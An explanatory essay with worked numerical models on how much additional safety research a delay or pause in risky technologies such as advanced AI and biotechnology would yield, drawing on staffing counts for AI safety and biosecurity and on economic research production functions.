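# How much additional research would occur during a delay in a risky technology

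## What the question asks

Some technologies could cause a catastrophe if they arrive before people know how to control them. Standard examples are engineered pathogens, self-replicating nanomachines and AI systems more capable than their makers. A common proposal is to delay such a technology through laws, treaties or restraint by its developers, so that it arrives later than it otherwise would. Supporters of delay expect researchers to use the extra time to make the technology safer. How far they are right depends on how much additional research would be done in that time.

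The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that slowing the development of very advanced AI, or delaying its deployment, may make it safer because alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend) can continue in the meantime. Joe Carlsmith (2026) makes the same argument in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, writing, "Safety progress takes time." According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks a slower pace is worthwhile only if companies use the time to strengthen safeguards.

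None of these statements contains a quantity, though disputes over delay often depend on one. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk from superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) very low. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align it. He reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States could be enough. A disagreement like this depends on estimates of how much work the problem needs and how much of that work people get done in a year.

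### Two worlds, two arrival dates

Protective research is work that makes a technology less dangerous, such as safety methods, defences and testing. Additional research is the amount of protective research that people would do before the technology arrives if it were delayed, minus the amount they would do before it arrives if it were not.

Let P₀(t) be the protective research that people have done by year t without the delay, and P₁(t) the amount with it. If the technology would have arrived in year T and the delay lasts D years, additional research A is

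A = P₁(T + D) − P₀(T) = [P₁(T + D) − P₁(T)] + [P₁(T) − P₀(T)]

The left-hand bracket is the work people do in the extra years. The right-hand bracket is the change the delay causes before year T. This change can be negative, because funders may lose interest in a danger that is now further off, or a ban may deprive safety researchers of equipment. Comparing the two worlds on the same calendar date would measure only the right-hand bracket.

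Suppose a technology would arrive in ten years, with 100 people working on its safety throughout. A new law delays it by five years, and the safety staff falls to 80 because the danger now looks remote.

| Protective research, in researcher-years | Without delay | With delay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| By year 10, in both worlds | 1,000 | 800 | −200 |
| By arrival (year 10 or year 15) | 1,000 | 1,200 | +200 |

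The law reduces safety work by 200 researcher-years if the two worlds are compared on the same calendar date, but adds 200 if they are compared when the technology arrives. The second comparison is the relevant one for the danger, which begins when the technology arrives. A defence that is ready in year 13 would be three years late without the law, when the technology arrives in year 10, and two years early with the law, when it arrives in year 15.

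With the same figures, if the safety staff fell below 67, fifteen years of work would amount to less than the original ten, and the delay would leave people worse prepared than no delay. A policy that slows all research by the same proportion postpones the technology without increasing the total research done before it arrives.

Nobody can observe both worlds. Every figure for additional research therefore rests partly on a guess about what people would have done otherwise.

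### Protective, hazardous and shared work

People do more than protective research during a delay. Some may continue hazardous research, which brings the dangerous technology closer, and many work on inputs to both kinds of research, such as computing in AI. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of a group that proposes a worldwide halt to training the most advanced AI models, says the halt could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. A more efficient method would let safety researchers run more experiments on the same chips, but it would also let someone evading the halt train a stronger model on fewer chips.

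A rule that stops shared work also reduces protective research. Carlsmith considers this one of the hard parts of restraining AI, because the restraint has to leave room for the alignment research that justifies it. Good intentions also don't determine which category a piece of work belongs to. Convergence Analysis, a research group, lists as an open question how likely work to reduce AI risk is to speed up AI.

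Sorting research by its effect on danger goes back to a policy idea called differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002). The policy is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Bostrom argued that governments probably cannot prevent a technology with large commercial potential, and that no ban will be completely effective. Imperfect regulation may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal with nanomachines that replicate in the wild. He thought people could still influence how fast various technologies develop, and perhaps in what sequence. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Nielsen credits Bostrom's paper with the term, but not the concept.

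In biotechnology, Bostrom's proposal means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while holding back biological weapons agents for as long as possible. He counted advances that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless responsible countries made them. The proposal focuses on the relative speed of protective and dangerous technologies. Delaying both the vaccine and the weapon by five years does not change the interval between them.

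Calling research "protective" also requires naming the hazard it protects against, because the same project can reduce one risk and create another. In 2002, Bostrom considered superintelligence dangerous but wanted it early because it could speed up the building of defences against nanotechnology. He thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

### Effort and output

Research effort is the people, money, equipment and computing power that go into research. Research output is the knowledge that results or, in models of risk, the reduction in danger. The researcher-years in the table above measure effort. They are fairly easy to count but are little guide to safety by themselves, since a thousand researcher-years may solve a problem or make almost no progress on it. In its questions about AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology, Convergence Analysis asks separately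 how hard the various developments are and how much effort will go into them.

Models of delay often leave out research effort. In Bostrom's 2026 paper, the probability that a launch ends in catastrophe falls as the launch is postponed, at a rate that the user of the model chooses. If the probability starts at 10% and falls by a fifth each year, three years of waiting bring it to about 5%. The rate combines how many people work on safety, how productive they are and how hard the problem is. Two users may therefore choose the same rate for quite different reasons, and the model has no obvious way to represent a policy that halves the safety staff.

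In that paper, safety work has two kinds of output: changes that make a system less likely to cause harm, and better knowledge of how dangerous the system is. That knowledge helps only if the people who decide on deployment are willing to act on it.

The units of effort may also change. Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are too scarce and too slow, and he hopes AI systems will do much of the work. Counting people would then leave out most of the effort, though he adds that the amount of time those systems had would still matter.

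### Ways to arrive late

In a pause, research that advances the hazardous technology stops for a period. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* mentions the March 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The group behind the proposed worldwide halt has about ten years in mind, during which factories would make only chips that can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Neither proposal would take away the systems people already have. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, says that during any stop to more powerful AI, businesses could keep using today's models and researchers could keep studying them.

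A slowdown only lowers the pace. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year. According to NDTV Profit, Amodei prefers checkpoints. In one possible version, a model that reaches a set level of capability could go no further until its developer had evidence of specific safety properties. Such a rule reverses the usual calculation, because the length of the delay isn't fixed in advance and slow safety research makes it longer.

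With a late start, hazardous research begins later than it otherwise would. The extra years come before anyone has built a prototype, so protective researchers have little to work with beyond theory and related technologies. With delayed deployment, at the other extreme, developers complete the technology and then hold it back. Bostrom's 2026 paper treats the launch date as the time until the system exists plus a deliberate wait. For many of his settings, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly, partly because researchers can examine the real system during the pause.

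In this last case, "arrival" is ambiguous. If the danger begins when people use the system widely, deployment is the arrival, and all the research done during the wait counts as additional. If the system could escape from the laboratory or be stolen, part of the danger begins as soon as it exists, and research during the wait comes too late for that part. Anyone estimating additional research has to state which event they count as the arrival.

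People also want technologies to come later for different reasons. *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* (Michael Aird, posting as MichaelA, 2021) distinguishes three. Ordering means that the technology comes after a particular development that makes it less dangerous. Gradualness means that it comes in many small steps instead of a few large jumps, so people get more warnings and more time to work with a decent understanding of what they face. Distance from now means that it simply comes later, which helps because risk-reducing work is already under way and more of it will be done by then.

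One reader of the post, tessa, replied with examples from biotechnology. Ordering matters for cheap benchtop DNA printers, which should come after decent screening mechanisms. Gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, may need to be released gradually so that people can watch how the drives behave. For heritable editing of human genes, distance would give societies time to develop norms.

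The total amount of additional research corresponds most closely to distance from now. Aird says that anyone who cares about distance should want better estimates of how much risk-reducing work is under way and how much will occur in future years. Ordering depends on whether particular developments come before the risky technology. If the screening system will be ready before the printers anyway, five more years of work on it add to the total without changing the order. A small amount of additional research may be enough if a single missing result would make the printers safe. Aird considers distance a less targeted protection but also a less brittle one, because nobody has to pick the crucial development in advance.

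The three also may not change together. A later date may mean less gradual progress if computing hardware accumulates while software lags, because a software advance can then use all of that hardware at once. And some benefits of a later date have nothing to do with research. Aird mentions that international relations might improve for reasons such as trade, which would make a later arrival safer even without extra safety work.

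### What waiting does to risk

A state risk is a danger that comes from being in a certain condition, and it grows with the time spent in that condition. *State vs. step risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, gives asteroids as an example. Unless people learn to deflect them, a collision is more likely by 2030 than by 2029. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet. At a hazard rate of 0.1%, ten years of exposure carry a risk of about 1%.

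A step risk comes from making a transition, and its size generally does not depend on how long the transition takes. The wiki entry gives the arrival of advanced AI as perhaps the clearest example. The term comes from Bostrom. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) calls the same thing transition risk, a name taken from the philosopher Toby Ord.

Waiting does not reduce a step risk unless something changes in the meantime, and the change that supporters of delay mainly expect is more protective research. State risks accumulate during the wait. Bostrom compares this to a heart patient who can postpone a dangerous operation in the hope of a safer method, but who runs a small risk of dying each day. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying superintelligence, which might itself reduce most other dangers, tends to lower total risk if the risk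 from AI is high relative to all other risks combined, and to raise it otherwise.

### From a pause to its value

Converting the length of a pause into its value takes several steps, and part of the benefit can be lost at each one. Invented figures make the steps easier to follow.

Suppose governments agree on a 24-month pause. Some developers evade it and others catch up quickly afterwards, so the technology arrives only 15 months later than it otherwise would have. These 15 months are the net delay. During them, 400 people work on protection, the same number as before, which adds 500 researcher-years to the 2,000 they would have completed by arrival without the pause. Their output may grow by less than 25% if they had already solved the easier problems. In this example, the added research lowers the chance of a catastrophe at arrival from 10% to 9%.

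The pause's value equals that one percentage point minus the harm done by waiting. If the hazard rate from other sources is 0.1% a year, waiting 15 months adds a little over a tenth of a percentage point of state risk. People also go 15 months longer without the technology's benefits. For superintelligence, Bostrom includes among these benefits preventing many of the 170,000 deaths that now occur every day.

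## How much research effort a delay adds

In the example of the 24-month pause, the same 400 people worked on protection before and during the delay. Real research fields grow and shrink, and news of a delay can change how many people join or leave. The effort a delay adds therefore depends on what makes the field grow. Two extra years add a great deal of effort if the field grows by a fixed percentage every year regardless of progress on the technology, but they may add very little if the field grows because the technology is getting close.

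### One delay, three answers

Suppose that 100 people work on the safety of a technology today, and that a policy delays the technology's arrival from ten years from now to twelve. The calculations below use these invented numbers.

If the staff stays constant, 100 people do 1,000 person-years of work in ten years and 1,200 in twelve. The two-year delay therefore adds 20% to both the time and the work.

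Now suppose that the field grows continuously at 20% a year by the calendar. Researchers train students, who train others, and nobody changes plans when the arrival date moves. The staff after t years is 100e^(0.2t), and the work people do before arrival is the area under that curve:

Without the delay: ∫₀¹⁰ 100e^(0.2t) dt = 500(e² − 1) ≈ 3,195 person-years

With the delay: ∫₀¹² 100e^(0.2t) dt = 500(e^2.4 − 1) ≈ 5,012 person-years

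The two-year delay increases total research effort by 57%. The extra years come when the field is largest, growing from 739 people in year 10 to 1,102 in year 12. More than a third of the work over the 12 years is done in those last two.

Finally, suppose that the field grows at the same rate, but that its size depends on how near the technology is. It has 100 people when arrival is ten years away and 739 at arrival, whenever that is. If everyone knows about the delay from the start, arrival is now twelve years away and the field has only 67 people. It takes two years to reach 100, and then follows the path it would have followed anyway:

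With the delay: ∫₀¹² 100e^(0.2(t − 2)) dt = 500(e² − e^−0.4) ≈ 3,360 person-years

| What determines the size of the staff | Person-years without delay | Person-years with delay | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it stays constant | 1,000 | 1,200 | 20% |
| The calendar | 3,195 | 5,012 | 57% |
| Nearness, with the delay known from the start | 3,195 | 3,360 | 5% |

If research effort depends on how near the technology is, the two-year delay adds only two years of low effort at the beginning. By year 10, researchers have done 1,053 fewer person-years of work than they would have without the delay, because they have worked with less urgency throughout. They do 1,218 person-years in years 10 to 12, so the delay adds about 165 person-years overall.

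The faster a field grows, the more the effect of a delay depends on what drives that growth. At 10% growth a year, the delay adds 35% to research effort if staffing grows with calendar time, and 11% if it grows as the technology gets nearer. At 30% a year, the figures are 87% and 2%. A field's past growth rate is therefore not enough to estimate how much research a delay would add.

### When people learn about the delay

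The 5% figure applies if everyone hears about the delay at the start. Suppose instead that the same nearness-driven field expects the technology in year 10, but governments announce the two-year delay only then. The field already has 739 people by that point. If it keeps growing as before, it does another 1,817 person-years of work during the delay, the same as in the calendar case. If it stays the same size, it does another 1,478, which increases total research by 46%.

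The delay adds a lot of research even if the field adjusts its staff immediately and fully to how near the technology is. Its staff would drop to 495, the number suited to a technology two years away, and climb back to 739 by year 12, which adds 1,218 person-years, or 38%. In such a field, a delay repeats the staffing of the years just before it is announced. A delay announced at the start repeats two years of low effort, one announced in year 5 adds 14%, and one announced in year 10 repeats the busiest two years so far.

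Actual staff numbers would probably fall more slowly than this, since grants, employment contracts and doctorates run for years. An unexpected delay late in development therefore resembles the calendar case, even if people joined the field because it seemed urgent.

The way governments announce a delay also affects how much research it adds. Four surprise extensions of six months, each announced at the last moment, would add about 1,406 person-years to the nearness-driven field, compared with 1,218 for a single two-year announcement, because staff numbers would never have time to fall far. But people would probably learn to expect the next extension, and then the advantage would disappear.

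### How a delay could shrink a field

When research effort depends on how near the technology is and people know about the delay early, the delay adds so little research that modest losses can cancel the gain. In the example, a field only 5% smaller than the rule predicts would do no more work in twelve years than it would otherwise have done in ten.

The loss could be larger. Suppose that half of the 100 researchers leave when they hear that the danger has receded, and that the field then grows by 20% a year from the remaining 50. By year 12 it will have done about 2,506 person-years of work, 22% less than it would have done by year 10 without any delay. The break-even point is a loss of 36 researchers. Early departures reduce the total so much because each researcher who leaves would have trained others, and the field takes years to replace them.

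Some theory supports the idea that people put in less effort when a deadline is far off. *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025) models a person deciding whether to commit to a task of uncertain length, such as a research project, before a deadline that brings a bad outcome. While the deadline is distant, waiting does little harm, and the person procrastinates. As it approaches, waiting does more harm, and the person feels urgency again. If the deadline is very uncertain, that urgency may never return. In the extreme case, the chance that the deadline arrives tomorrow is the same every day, so someone who prefers to wait today will prefer to wait indefinitely unless something else changes.

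The model describes individuals, not research fields with employers and funders. Still, it suggests that a delay with no end date might weaken effort more than one of known length. People know when they need to be ready under a ten-year ban, but if a ban lasts until politicians change their minds, the technology could seem distant until shortly before it arrives.

### Why later years may have more workers

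In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, an influential paper from Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt (2015) asked how people should divide their efforts between a danger that might arrive soon and one that might arrive later. He expected the later danger to receive much more work in total, because people would have more years to work on it, the world would be richer, and more people might be paying attention. The EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* gives the same reason for working on near-term risks now: only people working today can deal with them, while others can deal with later risks when the time comes.

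Cotton-Barratt applied the argument to AI. He compared a "soon" scenario, in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, with a "later" one, in which it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. His first model gives the value of a little extra work on the soon problem, S, relative to the later problem, L:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will be to it, and r is the total effort it will receive before people need a solution. The formula assumes that returns diminish, with the value of extra work inversely proportional to the total, and that work done today does not affect how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt did not believe the second assumption and relaxed it in his next model.

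He collected estimates of the three ratios from researchers at the institute. The median answers were 0.22 for the probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total effort. Together, these make extra work on the soon problem about three times as valuable. The five estimates of the effort ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30. Individual answers differed enough that using one person's numbers instead of another's could reverse the conclusion.

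The ratio of 10 is the relevant figure for delay because it compares the work people would do before a late arrival with the work they would do before an early one. The midpoints of the soon and later periods are years 10 and 45, so a constant staff would do 4.5 times as much work by the later date. To do ten times as much, the staff would have to grow by about 4% a year. Growth of 20% a year for 45 years would give a ratio above 1,200. The calculation is rough, partly because Cotton-Barratt asked for effort weighted by its relevance, but it shows that the median answer is hard to reconcile with decades of rapid growth.

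In Cotton-Barratt's second model, a field grows because of the attention and work it has already received, so raising the total research ever done on a problem by 1% today leaves that total 1% higher from then on than it would otherwise have been. The model assumes that growth stays exponential until people need the solution. With the median estimates, work on the later problem is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier one. He called the assumptions probably unrealistic and thought the truth lay somewhere between his two models.

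This second model describes a calendar-driven field, in which people join because others already work there, so a later arrival date gives the field more time to grow. In Cotton-Barratt's soon and later scenarios, nobody knows at first which one is true, so people have no reason to behave differently in the early years. But when a law postpones a technology, people know that the date has moved. His argument that later arrival means more workers therefore applies best to delays that people do not expect.

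Cotton-Barratt also noted that people often prefer problems that are close and concrete. But they dislike looking foolish, and someone who prepares for a danger expected soon that never comes may seem to have wasted twenty years. He thought the dislike of looking foolish might be the stronger effect. He also worried that too much confident talk of AI arriving soon could make it harder to get attention later if the threat failed to appear. A successful delay could cause the same problem, because some of the public might conclude from the missed date that the warnings had been wrong.

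Extra staff help only if some of their work turns out to matter. In *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a forum discussion of the paper, a reader asked what preparing for early AI would involve. Cotton-Barratt suggested studying likely system designs, developing containment methods and collecting data on human values, but added that all of these could prove useless.

### The size and growth of AI safety

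In 2025, the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. In a comparable count in 2022, the figures were 300 and 100 respectively. *Field Building Analysis*, an online compilation of figures about the field, gives annual growth of 21% for technical staff and 30% for non-technical staff. The 21% is close to the rate in the worked example.

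The person who compiled these figures listed more than 110 organisations and estimated the staff of each from its website, LinkedIn and publications. For the growth curve, they counted each organisation's current staff in every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers, for instance, appear in the data from 2010. This overstates the field's early size and so understates its growth. A reader who had worked in the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people were doing such research then, compared with the compiler's earlier estimate of about 50.

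Part of the apparent increase between 2022 and 2025 comes from more thorough searching, because the later list includes organisations that the earlier one missed. Both lists also leave out many academics who work on safety but don't belong to an organisation that uses that term.

Even a single company's safety staff is hard to count. The 2025 list has 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg column reprinted in Mint, reports 119 safety staff there. For the column, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched public profiles, company websites and news articles, and found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Glass.ai included people on temporary fellowships and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic still said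 that 119 was much too low. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also objected to their figures, but none of the three companies provided its own.

The number of safety papers has grown faster than the number of people on staff lists. Three of the main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 9 safety papers in 2019 and 744 in 2025, according to a language model that classified papers by title and abstract. Safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 6.1%. ICLR and ICML had already accepted 999 safety papers in 2026, or 8.3% of their total, with NeurIPS still to come.

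Paper counts measure output, and researchers may relabel their work when a subject becomes popular. But safety papers increasingly come from outside the specialist organisations. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 that could be checked in 2026. A list of safety organisations would miss much of this growth, so total effort has probably risen faster than 21% a year.

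Spending is less well documented. *Field Building Analysis* puts philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110–130 million in 2024. That figure is second-hand and leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

The shape of the growth so far resembles the calendar case, at least for technical research. For policy and advocacy, a straight line also fits the data well, and linear growth would make a delay less productive. If the 100 researchers in the example gained 20 colleagues every year, a two-year delay would raise their total from 2,000 person-years to 2,640, an increase of 32%.

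### The size and growth of biosecurity

Biosecurity is a tiny or an enormous field depending on how it is defined. In *10 big projects for reducing bio x risk*, a staff member at the funder Coefficient Giving gives their own count of about 160 people worldwide whose full-time job is to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe that threatens humanity's survival. About 10 of them work on mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules that could evade many immune defences. A 2025 estimate put the number of people working on worst-case biological catastrophes below 100, but the two figures may use different definitions, so they don't give a reliable growth rate.

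Much more money goes to biosecurity in the broad sense, which includes public preparation for ordinary outbreaks. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* gives a very rough estimate of $100 billion a year in government spending worldwide. A commenter found about $23 billion for the United States in 2023 and disputed the author's claim that the country accounted for 90% of the world total. On those numbers the US share would be about a quarter, though the commenter also suspected that $100 billion was too high.

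An estimate of what a delay would add depends on which of these baselines it uses. At its current size, the narrow field would do 160 person-years of work in an extra year. The broad field would spend tens of billions of dollars in that year on hospital preparation, disease monitoring and vaccine work, but much of this would help little against a pathogen designed to defeat it.

### Does effort follow nearness?

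It is hard to tell from the record of AI safety which of the two explanations is right. AI systems have become more capable over time, so the field would have grown whether its size depended on the passing of years or on how near advanced AI was. The timing of the growth gives some support to nearness. Staff numbers rose slowly from 2010 to 2020 and much faster afterwards, and accepted safety papers went from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024, soon after chatbots had made recent progress visible to the public. But better chatbots also gave safety researchers working models, which they could use for tests that were impossible when the subject was mostly theory. They could still run such tests if more advanced systems were postponed.

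Some people in these fields expect others to be more motivated when a risk seems near. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the researcher Carl Shulman said that political momentum for safety measures would be much greater once there was clear evidence that AI had reached spectacular capabilities. The Coefficient Giving author appeals to urgency to recruit people to biosecurity, warning that AI is advancing quickly and may help attackers more than defenders in the near term. Neither has measured how people respond, but if both are right about what motivates people, announcing a long delay would weaken one of the main reasons for joining these fields.

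Training, by contrast, is a reason to expect a delay to add research effort, because it takes time however urgent the danger feels. AI safety fellowships expect to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, roughly twice the number of people counted in the whole field a year earlier. Many are inexperienced, and the field has too few senior researchers to supervise them. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, whose author has helped run several research training programmes, likewise calls the availability of mentors their biggest constraint. Where applicants are plentiful and mentors are scarce, a field grows about as fast as its members gain experience. A delay would give such a field time to absorb people who already want to join, and a moderate fall in applications might make little difference to its growth.

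That argument is strongest for AI safety in the near future. An unexpected delay of a year or two, while training programmes have more applicants than places, would probably add more research than a fixed number of researchers could do. Over a ten-year delay, funders and students would have time to turn to other problems, so current growth rates are much less useful for predicting what they would do.

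Government attention to biosecurity fits neither pattern. A workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (CGSR 2026) describes a "boom-and-bust cycle" of high-level White House interest in biosecurity leadership over nearly 30 years and six administrations. According to the summary, people had taken American leadership in the field for granted two years earlier. The word "leadership" appears only once in the 2025 National Security Strategy, in connection with financial markets. White House interest affects what agencies can fund, but it is not the same as research spending.

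Biotechnology advanced throughout those 30 years, so dangerous uses of it came closer even while interest was falling. If attention depends on politics, the amount of research a delay adds depends partly on luck. Suppose a field alternates between 50 and 150 researchers in phases lasting several years, with an average of 100. Two extra years add 100 person-years if they fall in a slump and 300 if they fall in a boom.

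## How research effort turns into results

A delay that adds 20% to a field's person-years may add more or less than 20% to what the field learns. People who work at the same time may repeat one another's experiments, and every discovery changes how hard the next one is to make. Economists describe both effects with a research production function, an equation that relates the new knowledge from a year of research to the number of researchers and the knowledge they start with:

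dA/dt = θ L^λ A^φ

A is the stock of knowledge, and dA/dt is the rate at which researchers add to it. L is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets how productive research is overall.

The exponent λ describes duplication. When λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much in a year. When it is below 1, they produce less than twice as much, because some of them pursue the same results or dead ends. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects new research. It is positive if earlier discoveries help, for example by supplying better instruments, and negative if each further step takes more work because people found the easy things first. When φ is 0, these effects cancel out, and a constant number of researchers adds the same amount of knowledge every year.

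Published estimates of λ average about 0.2, though they tend to be higher when economists measure effort by labour. At 0.2, doubling the staff raises yearly output by only 15%. In *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, Neves and Sequeira (2018) pooled estimates of φ, which measures how much past knowledge helps new research, and found a strong positive effect, but still below 1. These numbers come from studies of economic growth and may not fit a young field. A few hundred researchers with many unexplored questions may duplicate little of each other's work, and a new colleague may even make the others more productive.

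### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence on diminishing returns comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* measures research productivity for things that research improves, such as crop yields and computer chips, by dividing the yearly growth rate of each by the effective number of researchers working on it. That number is research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, so that a pay rise does not count as extra research. Research productivity stays flat if a fixed number of researchers can keep up a constant percentage growth rate.

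Research productivity fell sharply in most cases. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling at a fairly steady pace over those decades, so the productivity of chip research fell by almost 7% a year.

Bloom and colleagues report a similar result for medicine in their *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019). Effort in drug research rose ninefold from 1970, while the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend. Productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered to a fifth of its original level in 2014. They warn that the number of approvals does not reflect how important each drug is.

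The appendix also repeats the main calculations on the assumption that skilled wages rose one percentage point a year faster than in the original data. This allows for the possibility that the average graduate became less talented as more people went to college. The declines remain large:

| What research improved | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 |
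| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 |
| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 1.6 |
| Corn yields, narrow measure of effort | 1969–2009 | −8.9% | 6.4 |
| Cotton yields, broad measure of effort | 1969–2009 | +2.3% | −1.7 |

The last column gives the percentage by which research productivity falls when the technology improves by 1%. Without duplication, β equals 1 − φ. Research productivity fell faster per year in chips than in the whole economy, but chips also improved far faster. Each doubling of chip density reduced research productivity by about 13%, while a doubling of the whole economy's efficiency would reduce it by more than 80%.

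The estimated effect of a delay depends heavily on the choice of β. In a field that starts with little knowledge and has no duplication, the final stock of knowledge is proportional to total effort raised to the power 1/β. A 20% increase in effort then yields about 8% more knowledge with the economy's β of 2.5, and about 150% more with the chip industry's β of 0.2.

Later work broadly supports the decline in research productivity. According to the blog Nintil, a 2020 study by Boeing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States and also found a decline. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, from What's New Under the Sun, reviews the original cases alongside evidence from other papers and finds that technological improvements keep requiring more research.

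The dispute is more about what the decline means. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Suppose a fixed team of plant breeders raises yields by two bushels an acre every year. That is 2.5% growth when yields are 80 bushels and 1.25% when they reach 160. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, the breeders' productivity has halved, although they add as many bushels as before. Similarly, a safety team that removed one serious weakness from a technology every year could look less and less productive by that measure and still make good use of a delay.

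Duplicated work also makes this result harder to interpret. If λ is 0.5, an 18-fold increase in chip researchers raises useful effort only 4.2-fold. Ideas would then have become 4.2 times harder to find, and duplication would account for the rest of the 18-fold increase.

### Why years can be worth more than staff

Duplication occurs among people working at the same time, so it reduces the value of extra staff but not of extra time. If φ is 0, so that existing knowledge neither helps nor hinders research, and λ is 0.5, a constant staff of L people produces θ√L × T in T years. Doubling the years doubles the output, while doubling the staff multiplies it by √2, or about 1.41. A hundred people working for ten years and two hundred working for five both do 1,000 person-years of work, but the larger team produces about 29% less.

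If a ten-year project is delayed by two years, a constant staff will produce 20% more. To produce that much by the original date, the field would have to hire 44% more people at the start. If λ is 0.2, the average published estimate, it would need about two and a half times as many people.

Doubling the years of research still raises output more than doubling the staff when φ is not 0, although the totals change. With φ at −1 and little knowledge at the start, doubling the years multiplies output by 1.41, and doubling the staff multiplies it by 1.19. With φ at 0.5, doubling the years multiplies output by 4, and doubling the staff multiplies it by 2.

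Duplication also narrows the gap between a field that grows by the calendar and one that grows as the technology nears. In the earlier example of a two-year delay, the added output varies much less than the added effort if λ is 0.5 and φ is 0:

| What determines the size of the staff | Increase in effort | Increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it stays constant | 20% | 20% |
| The calendar | 57% | 35% |
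| Nearness, with the delay known from the start | 5% | 11% |

When staffing simply grows over time, a delay adds years when the field is most crowded, and many of the additional person-years are wasted. If staffing instead depends on how near the technology is, few people work in the field during the extra years, and each accomplishes more. The percentage increase in output is therefore twice the percentage increase in effort.

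### Work that has to happen in order

Extra people cannot always make up for missing time, although an exponent such as λ implies that enough of them can. Vaccine developers, for example, cannot test a vaccine before designing it, and they cannot learn how long protection lasts without waiting. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. If a safety method needs 100 person-years of work but its longest chain takes eight years, no number of researchers can finish it in seven. Delaying the technology from year seven to year nine could give them enough time.

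*Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, a forum post about the value of extra computing for AI systems that reason, gives another explanation of why it matters whether research is done in sequence. When all the effort happens at once, the best general strategy is to produce many proposals and pick the best. If the quality of proposals follows a normal distribution, the best of 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9, so a hundred times the effort produces only a modest improvement. When effort happens in sequence, people can refine a good proposal and explore what follows from it. Parallel effort is less limited if a few proposals are vastly better than the rest and people can recognise them.

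In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this idea to economic growth. He compared the research needed for "friendly" AI, whose goals remain safe for humanity, with the research needed for any other kind. He thought efforts to build friendly AI would most likely fail because so much of the work had to be done one step after another, above all developing a theory of how an AI system could improve itself without losing its goals. He expected this work to be mathematical and to depend on insight. He thought developers of unsafe AI could more easily combine many separate pieces and would benefit more from computing power. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to his post, likewise identifies the basis of the argument as the claim that safety insights build on one another more than advances in AI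 generally do.

He concluded from this that slower growth was probably good news. A richer world would have more safety researchers but also more people building AI, and the builders could divide up their work more easily than the safety researchers could. He wrote that he would prefer a world where unsafe AI was due in 2055 to one where it was due in 2035. He thought that trying to slow the economy would have very small effects and could be risky, and he did not recommend it.

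The research production function makes his argument easier to examine. Suppose the dangerous technology is ten years away, λ is 0.9 for hazardous research and 0.5 for protective research, and φ is 0 for both. If a weaker economy halves the staff of both fields, the technology takes 18.7 years. Protective researchers produce 29% less each year, but the extra years raise their total output by 32%. If a stronger economy doubles both staffs, the technology arrives after 5.4 years, and total protective output is 24% lower. The effect disappears if λ is the same for both fields, and reverses if protective work is easier to divide up and so has the higher λ.

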